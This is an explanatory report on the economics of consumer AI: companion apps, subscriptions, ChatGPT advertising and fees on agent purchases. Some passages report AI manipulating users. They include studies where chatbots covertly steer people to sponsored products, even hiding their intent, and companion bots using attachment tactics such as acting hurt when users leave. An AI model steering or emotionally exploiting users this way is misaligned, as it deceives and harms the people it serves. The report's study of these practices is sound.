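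The average participant also spent only about five minutes a day with a general assistant, which is very different from an hour with a romantic partner on Character.AI. In 2025, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton tested a companion app, Replika. They asked some of their 183 participants to talk to it for ten minutes a day for three weeks and the rest to play word games. Replika had no significant effect on people's social lives, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect.

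A larger set of trials by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, with 3,532 participants in Britain, is more worrying. They adjusted how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user and followed some people for a month. People came to enjoy the relationship-seeking models less over time, yet showed more signs of attachment to them. A month of emotional conversations did not clearly improve their wellbeing. Such users could be profitable for a while, since they keep coming back to something they enjoy less, but they are also the users courts and legislators are most likely to try to protect.

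### Lawsuits and the loss of younger users

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company, and other families sued over their own children's suicides or self-harm (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)). Character.AI settled several of these suits in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The same month, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company, alleging that its product encouraged suicide and isolation and exposed minors to sexual content.

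Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. Such a ban loses a companion company its youngest users' subscriptions, along with future revenue from the many who would have become paying adults. Age checks can also put off adults who don't want to show identification to use a chatbot they flirt with. The old conversations are a liability too. In November, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale of Character.AI because they feared for the privacy of children's chats, Harrison Dupré reports.

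In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they test their companions for harm to children. The FTC used its power to study industries, so the orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the answers could still lead to enforcement.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. They must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. Most of this is cheap to do. Lawsuits are the greater risk, because people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each. One $1,000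 payment would equal Character.AI's yearly revenue from about 190 users.

Washington State passed a law in 2026 that goes further and takes effect in January 2027. For minors, it bans several of the tactics that De Freitas and his colleagues found, such as acting hurt when the user wants to leave. It also bans asking minors to buy things to keep the relationship going. Oregon passed a law on AI companions the same year, and it lets users sue.

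China's rules on humanlike AI services forbid companies to encourage addiction or offer virtual intimate relationships to minors, according to 虎嗅网. A draft from December 2025 would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Europe has banned AI that manipulates people into significant harm since February 2025, and has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's parent company €5 million in 2025, partly for lacking proper age checks. If Replika's annual revenue was still about $17.5 million, the fine equaled almost a third of it.

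These laws leave adults free to use companions, so they don't rule out a profitable business. But they make profit harder for small companies, which can't spread the cost of lawyers and age checks over a billion users. Large companies could afford those costs and have cheaper computing, but they have more to lose from a scandal. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotic conversations for verified adults, then delayed the plan. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

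### How much companions could add

At Character.AI's revenue per user, a companion business would need about 15 billion users, almost twice the world's population, to match Anthropic's run rate of $80 billion. A billion users would bring in about $5 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI now makes from consumers in a quarter.

Revenue per user could rise. In the 2024 financial year, fans spent $7.2 billion on OnlyFans, where people sell mostly sexual content and private messages, which shows that people will pay a lot for the feeling of intimacy. An AI companion is also available at any hour, and its maker doesn't have to share the revenue with a human creator. But OnlyFans took about a decade to reach that level, and its fans spent less that year than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

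The long time people spend on companion apps hasn't produced much advertising revenue either. Assuming Talkie and Xingye had 20 million monthly users, they earned about 75 cents a year from adverts for each one, while Meta's apps earn about $70 a year per daily user. Part of the difference is that Meta has spent two decades building its advertising business, but many companies also won't want their adverts to appear during a user's emotional conversation with an AI partner.

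Users' attachment to an AI may be worth more to a company that earns its money from something other than companionship. If someone likes her shopping agent's personality, she may use the agent more often and be slower to replace it with a rival, even if she never pays for the personality. Meta or OpenAI could then earn fees on her purchases. This is the most plausible way for companionship to support the larger consumer business, but it is mostly speculation, because nobody has shown that a friendlier agent keeps its users longer. As a separate product, companions are growing quickly but are far too small to determine whether consumer AI overtakes enterprise AI.

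## Subscriptions and advertising

About 100 million of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week pay for it, and they supply most of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI earns from consumers each quarter. OpenAI earned almost nothing from the other users until February 2026, but it now shows adverts to many of them.

### What the plans cost

Most AI companies charge about $20 a month for a standard plan and far more for heavy use. The Gemini prices below date from January 2026.

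| Product | Free version | Cheaper plans, per month | Dearer plans, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, with adverts | Go $8 (with adverts), Plus $20 | Pro $100, $200 or $500 |
| Gemini | Yes | AI Plus $7.99, AI Pro $19.99 | AI Ultra $249.99 |
| Claude | Yes | Pro $20 | Max $100 or $200 |
| Muse | Yes | Subscriptions for heavier use | |

OpenAI sells Dots only as part of its subscriptions. Fortune reports that the company opened them to Plus subscribers on 2 December, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT pricing* also lists them in the Business plan, which starts at $20 a month per employee.

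ChatGPT's top price was $200 in September, according to CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*. OpenAI has since added a $500 plan, which includes faster versions of its GPT-6 models (OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* explains the differences). OpenAI has also introduced a cheaper plan, Go, which launched first in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month, less than $5. That November, OpenAI began giving Go to Indians free for a year.

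### Why the paying share limits revenue

Suppose an assistant has 1 billion weekly users and 8% of them pay $20 a month. Those 80 million subscribers bring in $19.2 billion a year, or $19.20 per user, which is close to what OpenAI earns. A third of all users would have to pay that price for the company to match Anthropic's run rate of about $80 billion. The company could instead raise its price to $30, but if a third of subscribers then left, its revenue would stay the same.

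The share of ChatGPT users who pay has grown. The Information reported in November 2025 that about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, were paying in July 2025, and that OpenAI expected 8.5% of 2.6 billion users to pay by 2030. The share is already about 8%, with less than half the users projected for 2030. Some of the new subscribers are probably on the cheaper Go plan, since OpenAI's consumer revenue, excluding adverts, averages about $16 a month per paying user, less than the price of Plus.

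If OpenAI had the 220 million subscribers it expected for 2030 and each paid $200 a year, it would earn $44 billion a year from subscriptions. That is little more than half of Anthropic's current annualized revenue.

A service with a large free audience can still have a large share of paying users. About 39% of Spotify's monthly users paid in the autumn of 2025. But people who want to avoid Spotify's adverts have to pay for one service or another, since Apple Music has no free version, whereas a ChatGPT user who reaches the free limit can switch to Gemini without paying. YouTube is probably a better comparison for ChatGPT. It had 125 million paying subscribers in March 2025, or around one in 20 of its viewers.

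The most expensive plans could add substantial revenue even with few subscribers. If one in every 1,000 ChatGPT users paid $500 a month, they would bring in $7.2 billion a year. But hardly anyone spends $6,000 a year on a chatbot for personal tasks such as recipes and holiday plans, so most of that revenue would depend on people using it for work.

OpenAI seems to be giving priority to people who can pay. On 3 December, Greg Brockman told staff that the company's main goal was now "time-discounted revenue", meaning that money counts for more the sooner it arrives, and that the number of ChatGPT users was no longer the measure that mattered. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Brockman said the free and cheap plans would stay, but that OpenAI would sometimes build new features for paying customers first.

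### From a test to a $3 billion run rate

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test adverts at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for Americans on the free and Go plans. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no plans for adverts in the Gemini app, as Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* promised that Plus and the more expensive plans would stay free of adverts. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports a weaker commitment, under which OpenAI would always offer some plan without adverts but might put them in other paid plans later.

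OpenAI's US advertising pilot began in February. Anthropic ran a series of Super Bowl adverts ridiculing the idea, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE. Six weeks into the pilot, OpenAI had more than 600 advertisers and annualized advertising revenue of $100 million, according to Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) describes this as over $100 million of revenue after six weeks, but at that annual rate OpenAI had earned at most about $12 million by then.

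In May 2026 OpenAI let businesses buy adverts on its website without going through a salesperson. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced an annualised advertising run rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers and adverts in more than 40 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that the run rate had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). By then more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, in 89 markets.

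Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access* explains that the August figure is a month's revenue multiplied by 12. The December figure is based on a single day's sales, Friar said, according to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026). So ChatGPT's adverts brought in about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, compared with about $5.5 million on a day before the holidays. If OpenAI had 30 days as good as Cyber Monday and 335 ordinary ones, it would earn about $2.1 billion from adverts in a year.

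Advertising revenue usually falls after the holidays, even at companies that are growing fast. Meta's fell by about 12% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* pointed out in September that a run rate is a poor guide to any seasonal business. But ChatGPT's advertising revenue doubled between August and November without much help from Christmas spending, so it could still exceed $3 billion in 2027.

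If the run rate rose smoothly between these announcements, the adverts will earn between $700 million and $900 million in 2026. That is about a third of the $2.5 billion that, according to Mills, OpenAI told investors to expect for the year. AdClarity, an outside firm that tracks online advertising, estimated that companies spent $70.7 million on ChatGPT adverts in October, or about $850 million at an annual rate. Its estimate may well leave out many small advertisers and some countries.

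The journalist John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google, wrote in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026) that OpenAI hopes to repeat those companies' success, but that its situation is different. ChatGPT's adverts reached a $1 billion run rate in under 200 days, while Google needed almost three years from the launch of AdWords in 2000. But Google had to find users and advertisers at the same time, when few companies had budgets for online adverts. OpenAI started with an enormous audience and sold to businesses that had bought adverts from Google for two decades.

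### How the adverts work

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to keep a family of five dry on a camping trip in Wales. ChatGPT answers, and a separate system looks for an advert that fits the conversation, perhaps one for a large tent. The labelled advert appears below the answer. Depending on her country and settings, the system may also draw on her wider use of ChatGPT, such as an earlier conversation about her budget. OpenAI says advertisers can't see her conversations or influence the answer.

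Many ChatGPT conversations have no adverts. OpenAI doesn't show adverts to people under 18 or near health, mental health and political topics, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026). In March about 85% of free and Go users in the United States were eligible to see them, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day.

OpenAI first charged advertisers by the view. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price for 1,000 views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. By late April, advertisers could instead pay $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI says that in most campaigns, advertisers now either pay by the click or let its system bid for a result such as a sale. To count sales, the tent company adds code to its website that tells OpenAI when someone who clicked the advert buys a tent.

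When advertisers pay by the click, the risk moves to OpenAI, which earns nothing from an advert people ignore. Advertisers reported a click rate of about 0.91% for ChatGPT adverts, compared with about 6.4% for Google search adverts, according to the marketing site The State of Brand, which cites Adweek. At $4 a click, 1,000 views would bring in about $36 on ChatGPT and $256 on Google.

### How much each user brings in

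At its Cyber Monday pace, ChatGPT's adverts would earn $2.50 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, or $3 if it still had the billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in August. Meta and Google earn more than 20 times as much per user. The table's figure for Meta is four times its apps' third-quarter revenue, nearly all of which came from adverts. Google doesn't publish a total number of users, so the table uses the number of internet users outside China, where most people can't reach its services.

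| Business | Revenue, per year | Audience | Per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT adverts, before the holidays | $2bn | 1.2bn a week | $1.70 |
| ChatGPT adverts, Cyber Monday pace | $3bn | 1.2bn a week | $2.50 |
| ChatGPT adverts, OpenAI's projection for 2030 | $100bn | 2.75bn a week | $36 |
| Meta's apps, third quarter of 2026 | $257bn | 3.64bn a day | $70 |
| Google advertising, 2025 | $295bn | about 4.9bn internet users | $60 |

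The comparison slightly favors Meta, because Meta counts daily users while OpenAI counts weekly ones. Google also passes a good part of its advertising revenue to other websites and to companies such as Apple. Neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

Adverts are also still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Adverts made up 4% of that total before the holidays and 6% at the Cyber Monday pace.

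The projection for 2030 comes from OpenAI's presentations to investors, which Mills reported in April. Advertising revenue would rise to $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* adds that this assumes 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. The trade publication Digiday calculated that the business would have to more than triple every year to get from $1 billion in August 2026 to the 2030 target. OpenAI projects faster growth at first, since $11 billion in 2027 would be at least 12 times what the adverts will probably earn in 2026.

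### What could close the gap

The easiest way to earn more is to show more adverts. At $36 per 1,000 views, revenue of $2.50 per user per year means the average user sees about 70 adverts a year, or one every five days, while an Instagram user can see 70 in an evening of scrolling.

However, ChatGPT has less room for adverts than Instagram. In mid-2025 the average user sent about 25 messages a week, or 1,300 a year. OpenAI would make about $47 a year per user if it put one advert under every answer and each earned as much as its adverts do now. To reach its target of $36, it would need an advert under about three in four answers. Advertisers would also have to pay American prices everywhere, although many of the 1.5 billion users OpenAI hopes to add will live in poorer countries. OpenAI will therefore need to make each advert worth more, unless people use ChatGPT much more than they did in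 2025.

Better measurement of which adverts lead to sales could help OpenAI earn more from advertising. Suppose the woman going camping sees the tent advert, searches for the brand on Google the next day and buys the tent after clicking an advert there. The tent company will probably credit Google with the sale and spend more on Google. If it could see that she first saw the brand in ChatGPT, it might pay OpenAI more.

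Measurement can also show that an advert loses money. OpenAI's August announcement mentions an online shop that made $3 in sales for each $1 it spent on ChatGPT adverts. If the shop keeps 30 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, it earns 90 cents for each $1 it spends on adverts. Some of those customers would have bought from it anyway, so the true loss is larger. OpenAI chose this example to advertise its own service, so other advertisers may be doing worse. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, a few days before the announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT.

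OpenAI's best argument is purchase intent, meaning how close a person is to buying something. Someone who types "family tent" into Google reveals very little. The woman in the example has told ChatGPT how many people will sleep in the tent, where they are going and what weather worries her. An advertiser that sells the right tent should pay a lot to reach her at that moment. If people also start their shopping in ChatGPT instead of Google, advertisers will have to follow them. Google's shares fell by more than 12% in a day at the end of October. Battelle attributed the fall to the first proof that AI answers are weakening Google's search business.

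The click rates don't support this argument yet. Someone who clearly wants to buy something should be more likely to click on a relevant advert, but ChatGPT's users click on adverts about a seventh as often as Google's. One likely reason is that ChatGPT has often answered the question before the advert appears. On Google, people have to click on something to get any further, and the adverts are at the top.

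Forecasters outside OpenAI have been more cautious. Axios cites an eMarketer forecast that AI search will take 13.6% of American spending on search adverts in 2029, up from 0.7%. That would be about $26 billion across all companies, while OpenAI alone projects $53 billion worldwide for the same year. eMarketer made its forecast in 2025, before ChatGPT had any adverts, so it may be too low.

### Thompson's case for adverts based on a profile

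In his January interview with John Collison, Thompson called OpenAI's adverts "terrible", although he had wanted the company to sell advertising for years. He objected to matching adverts to the user's current question. OpenAI has to wait for someone to start a conversation that suits one of its advertisers, which makes the market much smaller. Matching adverts also make people suspicious. If ChatGPT recommends a large tent and an advert for one appears underneath, the user may wonder whether the tent company paid for the recommendation, even if OpenAI repeatedly denies it.

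He would prefer adverts unrelated to the answer. OpenAI would learn each person's interests over time, as Meta does, and show them things they are likely to want. In his experience, the best Instagram adverts are for products he had never heard of. With search adverts, companies more often pay for customers who were already looking for them by name.

ChatGPT's usage figures support his view of the market's size. Only about 2% of messages in mid-2025 were about products to buy, or about 26 a year for the average user. If OpenAI put an advert under each one, it would earn about $1 a year per user at its current click rate, and less than $7 at Google's. It already earns more than $1, so its adverts must also appear beside messages on many other subjects, such as home repairs or learning a language. If a fifth of all messages suited some advertiser and people clicked as often as they do on Google,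 OpenAI could earn about $67 a year per user, close to what Meta makes. Adverts based on a user's profile wouldn't depend on the subject of the message.

But an advert unrelated to the user's question doesn't make use of the purchase intent that OpenAI is trying to sell. A sensible compromise is to match adverts to the question when someone is shopping and to their profile the rest of the time. OpenAI has moved in this direction since January by letting the system draw on people's wider use of ChatGPT.

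Thompson himself pointed out other weaknesses. Pictures usually sell better than text, and people waiting for an answer are less receptive to adverts than people killing time on Instagram. He accepted that users may learn to ignore anything that looks like a banner, which he called "a huge concern". He also thinks Google has a better option than OpenAI, which has only ChatGPT to put adverts in. Google could keep Gemini permanently free of adverts and use what people tell Gemini to choose better adverts for YouTube and Search.

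Collison asked whether a profile would include everything people say to the chatbot, and whether adverts might then become so accurate that they frighten people, much as many believe that Meta listens through their phone's microphone. Thompson called this "a made-up concern". He argued that people say they care about privacy, but most prefer seeing adverts to paying for Facebook when they have the choice.

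People making that choice have to weigh privacy against money, and they choose differently when privacy is free. In 2021 Apple began making iPhone apps ask for permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, and Meta estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. If ChatGPT offers a simple switch that stops it using past conversations to personalise adverts, many people will probably use it.

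People also tell a chatbot things they would never post on Instagram, such as that they have had a miscarriage, are in debt or are thinking of leaving their husband. Keeping adverts out of a conversation about pregnancy does little for a woman who has miscarried if the pregnancy stays in her profile and she sees adverts for prams in an unrelated conversation a week later. OpenAI could leave sensitive subjects out of the profile, but its system would have to recognise them reliably across billions of messages a day. Thompson is probably right that most people would tolerate profiling, but a few mistakes of this kind could do a lot of damage.

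### Whether people notice adverts in answers

Friar said in December that investors ask her most about trust and about how OpenAI will earn money from its users, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). Experiments suggest the two conflict, because adverts work best when people don't recognise them.

In 2025, Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of a chatbot they had built to work adverts into its answers. Each of the 179 participants completed tasks with a version that had no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. Participants had trouble noticing the adverts, and rated the answers with unlabelled adverts more highly than the others. When the researchers told them about the adverts, participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and said they trusted the chatbot less.

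In 2026 Francesco Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 people, across two experiments, to pick an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". On the search page, which gave sponsored books better positions, 22.4% of people picked one. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% did, and most never noticed the steering. A "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than 10% of people detected those intentions.

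People would presumably be harder to persuade if they were spending $400 on a tent rather than choosing a free e-book. OpenAI's current adverts also sit outside the answer, and ChatGPT doesn't promote them, so neither experiment shows that they mislead anyone. The experiments do show how much more OpenAI could earn if it broke its promise to keep adverts out of the answers. Undisclosed adverts would probably break American consumer law, but the result for labels suggests that a company could obey it by disclosing them and still steer people very effectively.

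### Whether adverts make people leave

OpenAI says its measures of trust have "remained strong" as adverts spread, but hasn't published those measures. In the first weeks, users rated fewer than 7% of adverts as having low relevance, according to AllMind's *OpenAI surpasses $100 million in annualized ChatGPT ad revenue*. ChatGPT's audience kept growing through the summer, so adverts haven't driven people away in large numbers. It might have grown faster without them, but showing that would require comparing users who see adverts with similar users who don't. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a chatbot.

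Since 2013, Facebook has kept a small random group of users free of adverts. In a study published in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 53,166 users, some with adverts and some without, to put a price on giving up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, with no significant difference between the two groups. The study was large enough to rule out adverts reducing Facebook's value to the median user by more than about 10%.

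The music service Pandora varied the number of adverts for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months ending in 2016. Each extra advert per hour cut listening time by about 2% and the number of listeners by almost as much. The effect built up slowly, so a one-month test would have found only about a third of it.

Pandora's adverts interrupted the music, while people can scroll past the ones on Facebook. ChatGPT's are closer to Facebook's, which is encouraging for OpenAI as long as they stay below the answers and don't appear under every one. But the Pandora result suggests that OpenAI needs to wait a long time before concluding that adverts are harmless, and it had shown them for less than ten months when it announced the $3 billion.

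People who dislike ChatGPT's adverts can also leave more easily than Facebook's users could, because their friends don't have to move with them. Anthropic has promised to keep adverts out of Claude. Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing adverts in 2024 but had dropped them by February 2026 because it feared that users would start to doubt its answers. Google is the greater threat because it can fund an advert-free Gemini with the adverts it sells elsewhere, and it gains more from doing so as OpenAI adds more adverts to ChatGPT.

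## Fees on what agents buy

An AI company can also charge shops for sales made through its agent. Meta plans to do this with Muse. On the October call, Zuckerberg said the company would start earning money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it normally does with a new product. *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, notes that he cited Muse's computing bill and the amount of shopping people were already doing through it. OpenAI had tried charging shops a year earlier but gave up within about six months.

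### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a man's vacuum cleaner breaks, and he asks his agent to find a new one that handles dog hair and costs no more than $200. If he is on a free plan, the AI company pays for the computing and earns nothing from the request unless he buys.

The agent then chooses a product. It can read reviews and shop websites, or use product feeds, which are files where merchants list their goods, prices and stock. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has been taking more of its suggestions from sources that supply feeds. A shop may pay nothing at this step, although it could buy an advert to appear near the suggestions.

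Next, the agent needs access to the shop. If the shop has an agreement with the AI company, the agent can send it an order directly. Otherwise the agent opens the website and clicks through it as a person would. Usually nobody pays for this access, but the shop pays to serve the pages.

In June 2026 Visa put its payment network inside ChatGPT, according to Sunil's *Visa partners with ChatGPT, enabling the chatbot to independently shop for you* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a feature from November that lets eligible American subscribers link credit cards to their agents and approve purchases with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. The shop pays a fee on the card transaction, which the payment company, the card network and the buyer's bank share. At the payment company Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, the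 fee on a $200 vacuum cleaner is $6.10.

If the shop has agreed to a 3% fee, it also owes the AI company $6. Say the shop paid $140 for the vacuum cleaner and $12 to deliver it. It makes $35.90 on the sale, compared with $41.90 if the man had gone straight to its website.

The man may then send the vacuum cleaner back because it is too heavy. The shop refunds his $200, usually loses the card fee and the delivery cost, and will want its $6 back from the AI company. The National Retail Federation, an American trade body, estimates that shoppers return about a fifth of what they buy online, so an AI company could have to refund about a fifth of its fees.

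An agent's mistakes are hard to settle. If it orders the wrong item, the buyer can't easily call it fraud, because he told the agent to buy something. International Business Times reports that buyers who use ChatGPT Wallet keep their card's existing protections, but banks designed most of those for stolen cards and goods that never arrive. The shop will probably absorb the cost by accepting a return, which gives it another reason to be wary of agents.

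### What Muse's shoppers spend

Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than a quarter of Muse users shopped with it and that their average order was over $200. Meta hasn't said how often they order or what fee it will charge.

The $200 average includes travel, according to 东方财富网's summary of the call. A few expensive trips can raise an average a lot. For example, nine household orders of $80 and one $1,300 holiday average just over $200. Fees on travel also differ from fees on household goods, so total fees depend on how much of the spending is travel.

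"Shopping" may not always mean buying. According to 东方财富网's translation, a quarter of users do something related to shopping, and Posttoday (2026), a Thai news site, reports that they use Muse to help with it. Some may have compared prices and then bought elsewhere, or bought nothing.

Outside data supports these order sizes. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, found that Muse's average order was $219 over the 90 days to 24 November (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week*). Muse placed 51% of the agent orders Forter detected in the week to 22 November, followed by Grok with 24% and ChatGPT with 22%. Over the full 90 days, Muse accounted for 45% of orders and 43% of spending, so the average order across all agents was about $229. Large orders therefore seem typical of agents in general rather than particular to Muse. Forter's data covers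 only shops that use its service, and these shares don't show how many orders agents placed.

The first people to shop with Muse are probably not typical consumers. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Muse's early shoppers do trust it that much, and many have presumably bought a lot online for years. Later users may spend less, or use Muse only to browse.

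### How much the fees could bring in

Meta has published neither its fee nor how often people order, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose each shopper places one $200 order a month and Meta charges 3%. Meta would collect $72 a year from each shopper, on $2,400 of orders. If a quarter of users shop, that averages $18 per user. For the 10 million people who had set up Muse by October, the total would be $180 million a year, which Meta's other apps earn in about six hours.

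Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's apps earn from the same people. The table shows how much each user would have to spend through an agent to generate $300 a year, a low version of that target, at the rates shops already pay for similar services. It does not account for returned purchases.

| Existing charge | Rate | Spending per user for $300 a year | Spending per shopper, if a quarter shop |
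|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment through Stripe | about 3% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Amazon's commission to websites that send it buyers (affiliates) | often 3–4% | $7,500–$10,000 | $30,000–$40,000 |
| Etsy's fee to sellers | 6.5% | about $4,600 | about $18,500 |
| Amazon's fee to outside sellers | mostly 8–15% | $2,000–$3,750 | $8,000–$15,000 |
| Hotel booking sites | about 15% | $2,000 | $8,000 |

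Americans spent about $1.2 trillion with online retailers in 2025, or roughly $4,500 per adult. Travel booked online would add perhaps $1,000 per adult. If an agent charged 3%, about the same as a card payment fee, it would earn only about $165 a year from the average adult, even if it handled all of these purchases. To earn $300 at a 10% fee, it would have to handle more than half of them by value.

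Fees of 10% or more are plausible because merchants already pay heavily to find new customers. For the online shop in OpenAI's August announcement, ChatGPT adverts cost a third of the sale price. A merchant like that would pay a 10% fee for a customer it would not have reached otherwise.

A merchant won't want to pay 10% for a regular customer who now orders through an agent. Sunny K S points out that merchants will need to tell extra sales from those they would have made anyway, which is difficult when the agent doesn't reveal what else the customer was considering. Affiliate schemes have the same problem, because a coupon website can collect a commission on someone who had already filled her basket. This is one reason their rates tend to be low.

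Travel bookings would increase Meta's fee income. If $1,000 of a shopper's $2,400 went on hotels at 15% and the rest on goods at 3%, Meta would collect $192 a year instead of $72. But that assumes Meta deals with the hotels itself. If it sends the booking to Expedia, Expedia will keep a large part of the 15%.

### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT. It began with American sellers on Etsy and charged the merchant a fee on each completed sale. The Information reported in January 2026 that merchants who use Shopify, which provides the software behind millions of online shops, would pay OpenAI a 4% fee.

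The best test came from Walmart, which offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025. People who could buy inside ChatGPT did so at about a third of the rate of people who clicked through to Walmart's website, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair to ChatGPT, since people who click through to a shop are probably keener to buy. Still, a threefold gap is large, and Walmart had another explanation. Instant Checkout sold one item at a time, and shoppers worried that they would receive several parcels.

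Walmart left in March 2026 and put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini. People sign in to their Walmart account, their basket appears in both places, and they pay in Walmart's system. Walmart reaches ChatGPT's audience and keeps the customer relationship and the data. That month, OpenAI said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

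OpenAI has continued in that direction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* describes a new tool that lets verified firms manage their profiles in ChatGPT, and agents that answer customers' questions for some American online businesses. Both fit OpenAI's advertising business better than a plan to take a share of sales. ChatGPT Wallet followed two days later, so OpenAI still wants its agents to buy things. But an agent that pays with the user's own card earns OpenAI no merchant fee unless the merchant has agreed to one.

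Instant Checkout's results are discouraging for Meta but not conclusive. Instant Checkout added a "buy" button to ChatGPT, a chatbot that much of its audience used for things other than shopping. Muse can fill a basket, log in to a shop and arrange delivery, which removes some of what Walmart's customers disliked. Forter's data suggests that people complete large purchases with such agents.

### Which shops let agents in

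Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora, Expedia and Shopify have signed up to work with Muse, according to *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026). Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter Exponential View, thinks Shopify is the most interesting because it would bring in thousands of small specialists and craftspeople whom Google has rarely served well. Those sellers also have the most to gain, since few people would search for them by name.

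Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how people's agents can deal securely with businesses' agents. Osmonbekov reports that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, acknowledged that adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses don't want to give up their relationship with customers. She expects more to join as agents prove safe.

Amazon refused. It asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse altogether and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

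The security concerns may well be sincere, since an agent logged in to someone's account can see their address and everything they have bought. Azhar thinks the real reason is money. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, mostly from sellers who pay for a better position in its search results, and those ads have little influence on an agent that goes straight to the right product. He also points out that Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other retailers' websites. That makes it hard to believe that Amazon objects to shopping agents on principle.

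### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow the assistant to shop in its store, and Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

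On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. An appeals court suspended her order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

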